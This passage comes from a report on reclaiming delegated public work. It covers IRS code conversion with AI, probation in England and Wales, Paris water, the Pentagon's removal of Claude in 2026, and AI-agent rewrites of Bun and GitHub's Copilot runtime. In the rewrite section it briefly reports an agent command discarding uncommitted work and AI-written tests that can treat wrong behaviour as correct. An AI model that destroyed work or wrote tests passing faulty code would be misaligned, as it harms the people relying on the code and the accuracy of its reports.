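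Acting early probably helps, but it does not guarantee success. The Interior Department's system was only a year older than the Small Business Administration's, and the department does not expect to finish until August 2027. The Office of Personnel Management succeeded in September 2024, though its system was already 34 years old in 2019.

The master file's size also makes it hard to replace. When TIGTA looked for other organizations that had converted assembly code to Java, it found one private company that had succeeded, with 10,000 lines to convert, about 1% of the size of the master file. The IRS made more progress once it converted a few runs at a time instead of trying to replace everything at once, because it could compare each piece with a working original.

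### Can AI recover the rules?

The strongest reason to expect faster progress is that AI systems can now read old code, explain it in plain English and rewrite it in a modern language. An IRS technology executive says in Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is evaluating its tech investments and modernization* (2025) that the agency can use generative AI "to extract that logic from the legacy code". If it can, the retirement of the last assembly programmers would matter much less.

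The IRS had tried automatic translation before generative AI was available. In 2014, it began building a tool that recognized patterns in the assembly code, converted them to Java and checked that the results matched byte for byte. MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the government, found that the Java did not adequately capture the business rules and would be unmaintainable. An internal review found the Java more complex than the original assembly code. Programmers would still have had to learn how the old mainframe worked. In 2017, the IRS stopped trying to deploy the translated code and kept it as a reference for programmers writing new Java.

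The rules were hard to follow even in the Java that people wrote. In 2020, an independent contractor warned that finding and changing a rule would be "nearly as cumbersome" as in the old system, because the rules were still embedded in the program's code. The contractor recommended writing them separately, in a form that people who don't know Java could understand and manage. The IRS began improving its documentation, but did not plan to finish linking the requirements to the code until March 2024.

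The IRS now uses AI in the conversion, but there is little published evidence of how well it works. The Treasury Department's plan reports that AI-assisted tools improved the Java for the early runs of the master file, but does not give error rates or the amount of time saved. FedScoop counted at least 16 uses of AI in the agency's IT work, including a tool that produces recommendations and explanations for software teams. GAO found that more than a quarter of the entries in the IRS's AI inventory did not state how the use would benefit the agency. In December 2025, two members of Congress, Moore and DelBene (2025), wrote to the IRS to ask how it was using AI to convert master file code and what the risks were.

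Today's AI systems are far better at reading code than the IRS's old translator. In the penalty example, an AI system could probably find the $5 limit in seconds and write tests for balances on either side of $1,000. But it could explain why the limit exists only if the reason is still recorded somewhere, such as in a memo or a comment in the code. Someone at the IRS would still have to decide whether to keep the limit.

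Whether people understand the system again will depend on what the staff do with the AI's explanations. If they check each explanation against the old program and keep the results as a rulebook outside the code, the IRS could have better documentation than it has had for decades. But if they just ask the AI again whenever the law changes, the agency would come to depend on it as it now depends on its oldest programmers. That is a real risk, because AccComp's accountants rarely opened the explanations in their software.

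The IRS could measure whether the AI has helped to rebuild human knowledge by giving its programmers a proposed change in tax law and asking them, without the AI, which rules and accounts the change would affect. Running the change on test accounts would show whether they were right. If programmers who do well with the AI scored poorly without it, that would mean the dependence had moved to the tool.

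Staff cuts make it harder to do this well. Estimates of the recent fall in IRS technology staff range from 16%, in a TIGTA memo that FedScoop cites, to 27%, in Accounting Today's *After 'successful' season, new IRS problems loom*. GAO warns that the agency's AI projects are more likely to fail because of the cuts and the lack of a plan to fill gaps in AI skills. The IRS's leadership is nevertheless pushing for an "AI-first IRS" (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). The employees best able to catch a mistake in an AI's explanation of the assembly code are close to retirement, so the IRS should have them check the explanations before they leave.

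## Probation in England and Wales, outsourced and taken back

While the IRS depends on old software that it owns and runs itself, other government bodies depend on companies and charities that they pay to deliver services. Probation in England and Wales shows what happens when a government tries to reverse such an arrangement. Probation officers supervise people serving sentences in the community and people released from prison, and they advise courts on sentencing. The Ministry of Justice outsourced more than half of this work in 2015 and took it back six years later.

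### The hollow state and the intelligent customer

A *hollow state* is a government that pays for services and is accountable for them while others have the staff and knowledge to deliver them. *Governing the Hollow State* (2000) brought together Milward and Provan's work on the idea. *Managing the hollow state* (Milward and Provan, 2003) drew on a study of mental health services in four cities and discussed collaboration and contracting as two ways to manage a network of providers.

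Government Executive's *Can Public Policy Survive Without Government?* (2015) argues that a hollow state can still govern, "although differently", and that future officials should learn both good business practices and how to control them in the public interest. That is reasonable advice, but a government could manage its contracts well and still have nobody to do the work if the contracts ended.

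*Intelligent customer capability* is enough in-house expertise to specify, supervise and judge the work of a supplier. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) checks that nuclear site operators have it. An operator may hire contractors, but it remains responsible for safety. According to ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for inspectors, the operator needs people who can:

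- recognize when and where work is needed
- specify the work and set suitable standards for it
- supervise the contractor
- evaluate the result and decide whether to accept it.

Inspectors ask the operator how it wrote the specification, why it chose that contractor and how it decided the work was good enough. If a contractor prepares the safety case, the operator must still be able to take the lead in presenting it to the regulator. Inspectors also check what would happen if the operator lost the people in these roles, especially where only one person can do the job. Contractors who are trained and managed like employees can fill the roles, but ONR considers direct employment the most secure arrangement in general.

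This standard requires less than fallback capacity. ONR does not expect the operator to know enough to do a contractor's detailed analysis itself. If an important contractor left, the operator's own staff might only have to look after the plant until a replacement arrived, which works when other suppliers exist. A government that met the same standard for an AI system could tell when the system was performing badly but might be unable to do the work without it.

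### How the outsourcing failed

Thirty-five self-governing trusts ran probation in England and Wales until 2014, when the Ministry of Justice dissolved them and divided their cases by risk. A new public body, the National Probation Service, supervised the people most likely to cause serious harm. The rest went to 21 Community Rehabilitation Companies, which the ministry transferred to eight mainly private suppliers in February 2015. The contracts were worth £3.7 billion over their lifetime, according to *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2016), a report by the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament. The ministry hoped the companies would find better ways to rehabilitate people, and it tied part of their pay to reducing reoffending.

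By ONR's standard, the ministry was a poor customer. The National Audit Office's *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2019), a later review with the same title, found that the ministry poorly understood how the trusts worked and relied heavily on the trusts' own cost information. The ministry ended some pilots early and abandoned others before they started. It also modeled only a 2% fall in the volume of work. Two years into the contracts, volumes were between 16% and 48% lower than expected, which reduced the companies' income.

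The ministry had kept the contracts vague to leave room for innovation, which made it harder to penalize bad service. Payment by results also suited probation poorly, because reoffending figures take two years to arrive and depend on housing, jobs and drug treatment as well as supervision.

When they bid, the companies expected a combined profit of £269 million. By March 2018, they were on course to lose £294 million. The ministry feared that several would become insolvent and decided to end the contracts 14 months early, in December 2020. One owner, Working Links, collapsed in February 2019. The ministry moved Working Links' staff and services to a company with a different private owner, so supervision continued but remained outsourced.

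By September 2018, the public service was meeting 94% of its quarterly targets on average, compared with 53% for the companies. Inspectors rated work to protect the public and reduce reoffending negatively at nine of 13 companies and positively in ten of 13 public regions. But the companies supervised different people and were short of money, so these results don't show that private firms are worse at probation in general. The public service was short of staff, with 11% of its posts vacant in August 2018 and 20% in London.

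Changing and then ending the contracts added at least £467 million to what the ministry would have paid under their original terms. The ministry still expected to pay no more than £2.3 billion in total, well below the original £3.7 billion, partly because the companies had handled less work.

### The return in 2021

The ministry first planned to replace the old contracts with new ones, but in May 2019 it announced that the National Probation Service would take over all supervision. The House of Commons Justice Committee called the changes "well overdue" in *Early message to new justice secretary* (2019). PoliticsHome's *Stretched probation staff facing unreasonably high workloads watchdog warns ministers* reports that Lucy Frazer, then a justice minister, defended the plan by saying that inspectors thought the public service was good at protecting the public. Daisy Cooper, an opposition politician,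 agreed that the change was necessary but warned that it "will not be nearly enough".

In June 2021, more than 7,000 company staff transferred to a public service that already employed about 11,000. The government did not have to relearn the job, because it took on these staff and its own officers had supervised the most dangerous people throughout. The records were probably easier to combine because most of the companies had never moved to their own computer systems. By January 2019, 12 of the 21 had decided to stay on the government's systems and only two had connected their own.

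The government put the whole service inside HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS), an agency of the ministry, rather than restoring the old trusts. It kept buying some help from outside, and before the transfer it awarded 110 contracts, mainly to charities, for services such as housing advice and job training.

### Results since the return

The National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025) found that performance had worsened since 2021, even though the service had more staff.

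| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| All probation staff (full-time equivalent) | 17,777 (June 2021) | 21,396 (March 2025) |
| Qualified probation officers | 4,457 (June 2021) | 5,636 (March 2025) |
| Vacancy rate for qualified officers | 14% (September 2021) | 21% (March 2025) |
| Officers with four years' service or less | 28% (March 2021) | 38% (March 2025) |
| Staff leaving each year | 6.2% (March 2021) | 9.3% (March 2025) |
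| People supervised | 257,000 (September 2018) | 241,540 (March 2025) |
| Performance targets met | 8 of 16 (July 2021 to March 2022) | 7 of 27 (2024–25) |
| Cases with an adequate assessment of the risk of harm | 60% (2018–19) | 28% (2024) |
| Supervised adults who reoffended | 31% (April to June 2021) | 36% (July to September 2023) |

Several of these comparisons are rough. HMPPS changed its targets, and inspectors changed their methods and the areas they visited. The reoffending rate was unusually low during the pandemic, which makes the later increase look worse. But the agency's own audits in 2023–24 also gave the lowest rating to 38% of the examined plans for managing the risk a person posed.

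Local inspection ratings have been bad every year. In the year to February 2025, inspectors rated 14 of 24 probation units "inadequate" and the other ten "requires improvement", according to Guernsey Press' *Probation Service work to keep people safe ‘consistently insufficient’* (2025). HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) covers 19 more units, with eight rated "inadequate" and 11 "requires improvement". These ratings are slightly better, but the two groups of units may not be comparable. Both regions that inspectors had recently revisited scored higher for keeping people safe, which is the clearest sign of progress, although their work was still not good enough.

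Taking probation back has not made it cheaper. The National Audit Office gave a forecast total of £889 million for probation in 2015–16, including the private contracts. HMPPS spent £1.45 billion in 2023–24 and, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*, £1.34 billion the year after. Inflation accounts for part of the increase, and the totals may not cover the same services. The government has since promised a £700 million funding increase, which Civil Service World's *Union calls for probation to be taken out of civil service control* describes as a record.

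### Problems that outsourcing left behind

The service lost experienced staff through both the 2014 reforms and the reunification, and the National Audit Office attributes the higher share of inexperienced officers partly to each. Taking the work back therefore drove out some of the staff needed to do it. Hiring many trainees also raises the share of inexperienced officers, so the ten-point increase overstates how many experienced officers left.

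A trainee probation officer needs up to 27 months to qualify and cannot carry a full officer's workload before then. HMPPS met its target of 1,500 trainees in each of the first two years, but the number of qualified officers rose only from 4,430 in March 2022 to 4,582 a year later. It reached 5,312 in March 2024, after the first large group had had time to qualify. The agency would have needed more money and more training capacity to recruit more trainees. Inexperienced staff also had fewer chances to learn from experienced colleagues, who were overstretched.

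HMPPS did not know how many staff the work required. In 2022, it began checking how long officers spent on each task, mostly by asking them. Officers said, for example, that a first risk assessment and sentence plan took 7.2 hours, while managers thought six should be enough. Even using the managers' lower figures, HMPPS concluded in 2024 that supervision needed about 15,700 staff. It had planned for 10,300 and had about 8,300. These estimates are provisional, but an error of that size means HMPPS had been setting targets its staff could not meet. It is unclear whether outsourcing caused this lack of knowledge, since the ministry had not understood the trusts' work well in 2014 either.

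The evidence that fragmented data caused the poor results is weaker. Under the divided system, the companies, the public service and the prisons shared information poorly. Since probation returned to public control, officers have complained more about OASys, the government's risk assessment tool, which they say creates unnecessary work. A £26 million funding cut in 2021–22 delayed plans to improve the digital systems, and HMPPS does not expect to finish introducing OASys's replacement until the end of 2026. Inspectors still find that information is shared poorly with the police and other agencies, which a single probation service cannot fix by itself.

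### Pressures with other causes

The pandemic stopped courses meant to reduce reoffending and much of the unpaid work that courts impose as punishment. The resulting backlog lasted for years. In 2024–25, 63% of people finished their unpaid work within 12 months, against a target of 75%.

Prison policy put more pressure on probation officers. England and Wales were running out of cells, so the government released more than 13,000 prisoners early between October 2023 and June 2024 under one scheme alone, and officers had to supervise them without extra resources. Rules also kept changing. HMPPS counted about 100 proposals for new national changes to probation in 2023–24 and estimated that an officer would need a week to read the accompanying guidance.

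The people on probation also became more dangerous on average, for reasons that include changes in crime and sentencing. The number of community cases with a high or very high risk of serious harm, which only qualified officers can handle, rose from 19,399 in June 2021 to 36,413 in December 2024, or from about 4.4 per officer to about 6.5. If the number of these cases had stayed the same, recruitment would have reduced the load to about 3.4 per officer. Officers have other work too, but this suggests that much of the strain would have arisen even if the government had never outsourced probation.

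The timing also suggests that outsourcing alone did not cause the decline. Inspectors found adequate risk assessments in 60% of cases in 2018–19, when private companies still held most of the caseload. Some of the later decline may be a delayed effect of losing experienced staff, and some may come from the disruption of returning probation to the public sector. But even officers who were coping in 2018 might have struggled with the cases and rule changes of 2024.

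### A smaller service

HMPPS is trying to close the gap partly by supervising people less. Since April 2024, officers have generally stopped seeing people in the last third of their supervision after prison, with exceptions for the most dangerous. Since April 2025, they have ended supervision of lower-risk people after 16 weeks. The agency doesn't yet know how these changes affect public safety. Even with the changes, it expected to be 3,150 short of the roughly 15,000 supervision staff it needed in 2026–27. It hopes that better processes and digital tools, including AI that transcribes meetings, will do the work of about 1,700 people. Software may therefore take over some of the work that the government took back from companies.

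A minister told Parliament that the number of qualified officers rose by 7% in the year to June 2025, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Probation* (2025). HM Inspectorate of Probation warns in *National inspection April 2025* (2025) that recruitment alone will not improve the service, and that trained officers need stability more than additional processes. In August 2026, the probation union Napo still described the crisis as worse than the one in prisons, according to Civil Service World's *Probation Service crisis is ‘worse than prisons’, union warns* (2026).

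### Paris takes back its water

Paris took back its water supply in 2010, and by most accounts the transfer went well. Since 1985, the companies now called Veolia and Suez had distributed water on opposite banks of the Seine. Because they ran distribution and dealt with customers, they held the billing records and much of the detailed knowledge of the pipes. The city let their contracts run out at the end of 2009. Its own utility, Eau de Paris, then took over distribution, hired staff from the private operators and set up customer service and billing.

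Paris had kept far more of the necessary knowledge than a hollow state would have. For most of the private contracts, a separate company, 70% owned by the city, had produced the water and brought it to Paris. The city therefore already had access to engineers who understood the supply, and mainly had to add the local network and the customers.

Eau de Paris claimed savings of about €35 million in the first year, and the city cut its water price by 8% in 2011. Critics question how much of this was due to public ownership. The authority that supplies many of the Paris suburbs also lowered its price in 2011, after negotiating a new contract with Veolia. Paris might have saved some of the money by bargaining harder.

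Water supply is also easier to hand over than probation. The pipes stay in place when the operator changes, and each customer's records are short, whereas a new probation officer has to learn each person's history and gain some of their trust. Demand for water in Paris was about the same in 2010 as in 2009, but the probation service had to rebuild its staff while prisons were sending it more people to supervise.

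## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

In 2026, the Pentagon spent about seven months removing Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and gave most of Claude's work to other AI models. An AI model has no employees to transfer, whereas more than 7,000 company employees moved with the work when the British government took probation back.

### The dispute

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and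 that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and similar users six months to do so. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which excluded it from sensitive defense contracts.

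The courts have disagreed about the designation, which Hegseth made under two laws. On August 27, the California court ruled that he had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse thinks the court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Neither ruling required the Pentagon to keep Claude, and even the California court agreed that the department could choose its own AI vendor.

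### What the Pentagon had built on Claude

A source close to Palantir, the data company that hosted Claude on classified networks, told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that it was "simple to swap out the models". Rewiring whatever people had built around Claude took longer.

The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. According to a Reuters report in Air Force Times, Maven used prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source said that Palantir would have to install another model and rebuild parts of its software. Elsewhere in the Pentagon, programmers used Claude Code to write software. Developers had also built AI agents to sift through large amounts of data, and expected to lose them when the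 Pentagon stopped using Claude.

Users had to adjust too. People who work with a model for months learn which of its answers need checking. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, worried that users would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

Agencies that depended less on Claude dropped it within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on March 2 told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". It would have been better to identify the dependencies before announcing the change. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had once struggled to remake Fogbank, told its teams to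 pause work that used Anthropic's AI, so at least for a while some work was not handed over to people or to another model.

### Certification and delay

A new model needs security approval before anyone can use it on a classified network. One contractor told Reuters that recertifying the affected systems could take months. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that it could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one.

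The United States went to war with Iran the day after Trump's order, and the military was using Claude in the campaign. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. CBS News reported that her order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. Davies could exempt critical work with "no viable alternative", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). An exemption would have suggested that neither people nor another model could do the job, but it is unclear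 whether she granted any.

A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows, so the Pentagon's dependence was growing during the phase-out. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to go slowly, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Contractors debated whether to switch completely or to remove Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly.

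It was reasonable at the time to bet on a reversal. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, his chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". In late April, Trump said that Anthropic was "shaping up" (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Staff who expect a withdrawal to be reversed have little reason to hurry, because the sooner they comply, the more of their work may be wasted. A government that revoked an AI system's authority could meet the same resistance if its staff liked the system and doubted that the order would last.

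### How the removal ended

The deadline moved twice, from August 27 (Hegseth's six months) to September 2 (the 180 days in Davies's first memo) and then to September 29. A second memo from Davies, dated April 2 and obtained by Breaking Defense (2026), made the last change by restarting the 180 days.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon lined up replacements. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and on May 1 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. It was still testing models in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It is unclear whether he was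 counting systems, users or tasks.

On October 5, a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the BBC's reporting, notes that nobody has explained why this took over a month longer than Hegseth had allowed. The April memo explains most of the delay. The Pentagon was at most six days late in meeting the final deadline.

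The accounts of when Maven stopped using Claude are harder to reconcile. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, by Rozouvan and Barton, reports that the Marine Corps had decided by March 20 not to use Claude in Maven. But Genbeta reports that Claude was still in Maven more than a month after Hegseth's August deadline, and former officials and contractors told the BBC that the military used Claude for intelligence and for operations against Iran until late September. Both accounts could be right if most Maven users had switched while a few workflows still ran on Claude. Michael had an interest in making the move look quick, while most of the BBC's sources were anonymous and some no longer worked at the Pentagon.

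By either account, the removal was faster than Saunders's estimate for certifying a new system. Several rivals had comparable models and wanted the business. The Pentagon could also keep Claude running while it tested them, because Anthropic could not alter or shut down a copy it had already delivered. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. A customer whose supplier was hostile, bankrupt or able to switch the model off remotely would have had less time.

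### Where the work went

Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok, from SpaceX's xAI, faster than both. One IT contractor had told Reuters in the spring that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers. Neither offered measurements, and both were comparing one AI model with another, a choice for which the Pentagon needed only intelligent customer capability.

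Only one part of the work is known to have gone back to people. An official told Reuters that staff were sometimes using tools such as Microsoft Excel to search large datasets that they had previously queried with Claude. These staff took back a delegated task in the strict sense, which shows that some of them could still do it. The official did not say how many people were doing it, how long it took or how many mistakes they made.

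The conditions for taking back the work were also favorable. The military had used Claude for less than two years, so many staff had probably searched the same data without it. According to Kahn, Claude sat "on top" of existing software and worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent, so the older tools were still in place. After ten years of use, fewer employees would remember the old methods, and the Pentagon might have retired the older tools.

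The volume of work could be an obstacle even for people who remember how to do it. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude on a home computer produced as much as four hours on government systems, where the available AI could not run agents or read email. This is one person's impression of some tasks, but if the ratio held across an office, people would need at least 12 times as many hours to produce the same output without good AI tools. An office that had grown used to that output would have to hire heavily or do less.

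The Pentagon was also delegating more to AI while it was removing Claude. By May, more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's main AI platform. Another official told Vincent that members of the official's own team had to run each piece of work through AI at least once before presenting it, partly to force them to learn the skill. That is a sensible way to teach people to use AI, but it leaves them with less practice at working without it.

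Michael thought the Pentagon's mistake had been to rely on a single model, and the Pentagon now uses several. This protects well against a dispute with one supplier or a supplier that falls behind, but not against a flaw that all the models share. Maven had lost a supplier before. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir stepped in, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts. The removal of Claude is good evidence that a large organization can replace an AI supplier within months when competitors are ready, but it provides very little evidence about whether people could take over the AI's work.

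### The withdrawal of two models in June

Anthropic's other customers had a shorter interruption. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. Lawfare describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

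The Pentagon had chosen to drop Claude and had months to do it, while the customers in June had made no such choice. A company that uses a model over the internet also has no copy to fall back on once the developer withdraws it.

Little public evidence shows what customers did during those 19 days. The easiest options would have been to use one of Anthropic's older models, switch to a competitor or postpone the work, none of which requires people to do the model's job. A customer that did have people do the work would have learned about its fallback capacity, especially if it recorded how much they completed and what they got wrong.

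### Exit plans under EU law

The European Union requires financial firms to plan for the loss of a technology supplier. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. If a technology service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have a strategy for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business, breaching regulations or harming its service to clients.

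The firm must identify alternatives and plan how it would move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house. Its contract must also provide for a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing the service. Hegseth ordered such a period for Anthropic after the relationship had broken down, whereas a European bank should have one in its contract before it needs it.

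The act also requires firms to review their exit plans periodically and have them "sufficiently tested". A supplementary regulation from 2024 adds that plans must be realistic and based on plausible scenarios. Firms keep a register of their technology contracts for regulators, recording whether an exit plan exists and whether bringing the service back in-house would be easy, difficult or highly complex. Few other industries have to record this difficulty. However, firms assign the ratings themselves and may underestimate the difficulty if they haven't tested their plans.

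There is little public evidence on how well firms test these plans. A bank can hardly move its payment system to a new supplier and back as a drill, so in many tests managers probably just talk through the plan. This can expose a missing contract or an unrealistic schedule, but it is unlikely to reveal that staff have forgotten how to do a task.

Under a rule like this, the Pentagon would have had a second model ready and a list of what depended on the first. The rule would not necessarily have preserved any human ability to do the work. A firm can comply by planning to move to another supplier, and "in-house" means only that the firm runs the service itself. A bank that replaced a rented AI model with one on its own servers would have brought the service in-house, even if no employee had learned to do the model's job. To measure human fallback capacity, regulators would have to require a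 different test, such as having staff process one day's loan applications without AI and comparing their decisions and speed with the usual results.

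## Working information held inside AI systems

A bank whose staff can still judge loan applications may be unable to take that work back from an AI system because they lack its operational state, meaning its information about cases in progress. Suppose the bank switches the system off with 3,000 applications open. The system has told one applicant that a late payslip is fine, and it has put another application on hold because two documents conflict. Experienced loan officers could decide either case from scratch, but they would not know about the promise or the mismatch.

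Norsk Hydro's factories had a similar problem when they lost their order books, but those were designed for people to read, whereas an AI system can keep its working information in forms that were not.

### Where AI systems keep it

| Form | Who can copy it | Who can read and understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public | Nobody in full, though specialists can identify some of what the numbers represent |
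| Prompts and current context (the text the model is working from) | Whoever runs the software around the model, if they save it | Anyone who knows the work, if there isn't too much of it |
| Memory stores (notes kept between sessions) | The customer, if the supplier allows it | Anyone, if the notes are plain text; almost nobody, if the system keeps only numerical codes for them |
| Code and settings the AI wrote | The system's owner | Programmers, given enough time |
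| Arrangements between agents | Whoever logs the agents' messages | Someone with the patience to piece them together |

A model's weights are the hardest part of an AI system to read, but they usually matter least when people take back a function. They normally stay the same while the model works, so they hold its general abilities rather than details of current cases. But if a company has trained the model further on its own past decisions, an unwritten policy, such as leniency toward long-standing customers, might exist only in the weights. Staff could still discover the policy by testing the model on invented cases, but only while they have access to the model.

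Context and memory are easier to read but easier to lose. The software around a model often shortens a long session to a summary, which can leave out an important exception. Notes that an agent writes for its own use may be too brief for anyone else to understand. For example, someone who reads "Same fix as last time for the Leeds account" can't tell what the fix was unless they were there last time.

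Agents that work together also need rules about who does what. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes dozens of copies of Claude starting work in one shared folder. One put the unfinished changes aside, another brought them back, and then a command discarded uncommitted work. Sumner, who was supervising them, had the instructions changed to ban those commands. A person joining the project could read that rule, but if agents settle such rules among themselves, the rules may be visible only as a pattern in thousands of messages.

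### The Bun and GitHub rewrites

Software is a good place to study this kind of information because programmers keep the code and a history of every change. In 2026, AI agents rewrote two large programs in Rust, a programming language whose compiler catches many memory errors before a program runs.

Bun is a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Sumner created it in a language called Zig and sold it to Anthropic in December 2025. In May 2026, up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner merged the result into the main code after 11 days. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

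GitHub rebuilt the runtime of its coding assistant, Copilot, in about 14.5 weeks. The runtime is the program that runs Copilot's sessions and tools, and the new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust. According to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Stephen Toub of Microsoft, GitHub's owner, drove most of the work, while teammates reviewed it and built the parts that connect it to other software. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, puts the cost at about $120,000 for the AI plus three weeks of Toub's time. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says such a rewrite "wasn't affordable before agents".

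InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the GitHub team replaced one component at a time, in 128 proposed changes, while continuing to release new versions. Sumner replaced everything at once, because a gradual rewrite would have needed a lot of temporary code. The gradual method helps people understand the system better, since the team can learn each new part while the rest is still familiar.

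### How long it would take to read the code

At an illustrative 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,780 hours, or 45 working weeks, to read the 535,000 lines of the old Zig code. The Rust version has about 780,000 lines, which would take 2,600 hours, or 65 weeks. GitHub's runtime would take about 67 weeks.

Research on code inspection suggests that 300 lines an hour is already fast. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied several hundred programs from a training course and found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate. Even at that rate, reviewers caught only a little more than half of the defects. A 2006 study by the software company SmartBear of code reviews at Cisco found that reviewers did best below 300 lines an hour. At 200 lines an hour, reading the new Bun would take 98 weeks. These figures give only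 a rough scale, because the studies measured how well people find mistakes, and a programmer learning how a system works could skim repetitive parts.

Nobody could have read the code as fast as the agents wrote it. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines of Bun a minute, and it would take 260 people, each reading 300 lines an hour, to keep up. At that rate, Toub could have read about 36,000 lines in his three weeks, less than 5% of the new runtime, even if he had done nothing else. Jovanović notes that no human read all of it.

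Slower projects can produce code at a pace that a person can keep up with. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI coding tools, quotes Andreas Kling's account of converting part of the Ladybird web browser to Rust. Kling chose what to convert and in what order, and guided the AI with hundreds of small prompts. The work produced about 25,000 lines of code in two weeks, and one person could read that much in roughly the same time.

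A team that inherited Bun also wouldn't have to read all of its code before starting. About 27,000 lines are in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer takes over some of the compiler's memory checks. Reading those lines would take about 90 hours. They are a sensible place to start looking for the causes of crashes, although the marking doesn't help find errors in the program's logic.

### What the tests caught and what they missed

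Sumner relied on tests and on AI reviewers. Bun already had a large test suite, written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the same tests could be used on the new version. On one operating system, the suite ran 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the code only after every test passed on every platform, with none skipped or deleted.

At least two other copies of Claude also reviewed every piece of code. They saw the change without the reasoning behind it and were told to find faults. They caught real ones, including a bug that would have freed the same memory twice. But they were copies of the model that wrote the code, so they may have shared some of its blind spots. Sumner read many of the reviews and compared a lot of the Rust with the original Zig by hand.

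The port still introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed. In one, an agent had put a temporary number in the code, with a comment explaining that a later phase of the work would supply the real one. The temporary number stayed in place and cut the count of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects hit. The comment was a piece of operational state, a record of unfinished work written in plain English, but nobody read it in time among the 780,000 lines.

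Another fault appeared only in the version that users received, because the agent had put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from finished software.

Tests could therefore replace reading the code well when the aim was to reproduce what Bun already did. The IRS uses the same approach to convert its old tax software. Tests are less useful for deciding what a program should do next, because they record the expected result but rarely the reason for it. Engineer's Codex adds that agents miss the old system's hidden behavior, and a test suite can miss it too.

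The tests are also less useful if an AI writes them. According to a daily.dev summary, the team behind Microsoft's .NET platform used a coding agent for ten months and merged 535 of its 878 proposed changes. About two-thirds of the lines the agent added were tests, and the team found that these might treat wrong behavior as correct. A person taking over would then see a passing test and have good reason to believe the code was right.

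A good test suite is still one of the best things programmers can inherit when they take over code. It lets them change a part they don't fully understand, see what breaks, and learn from that.

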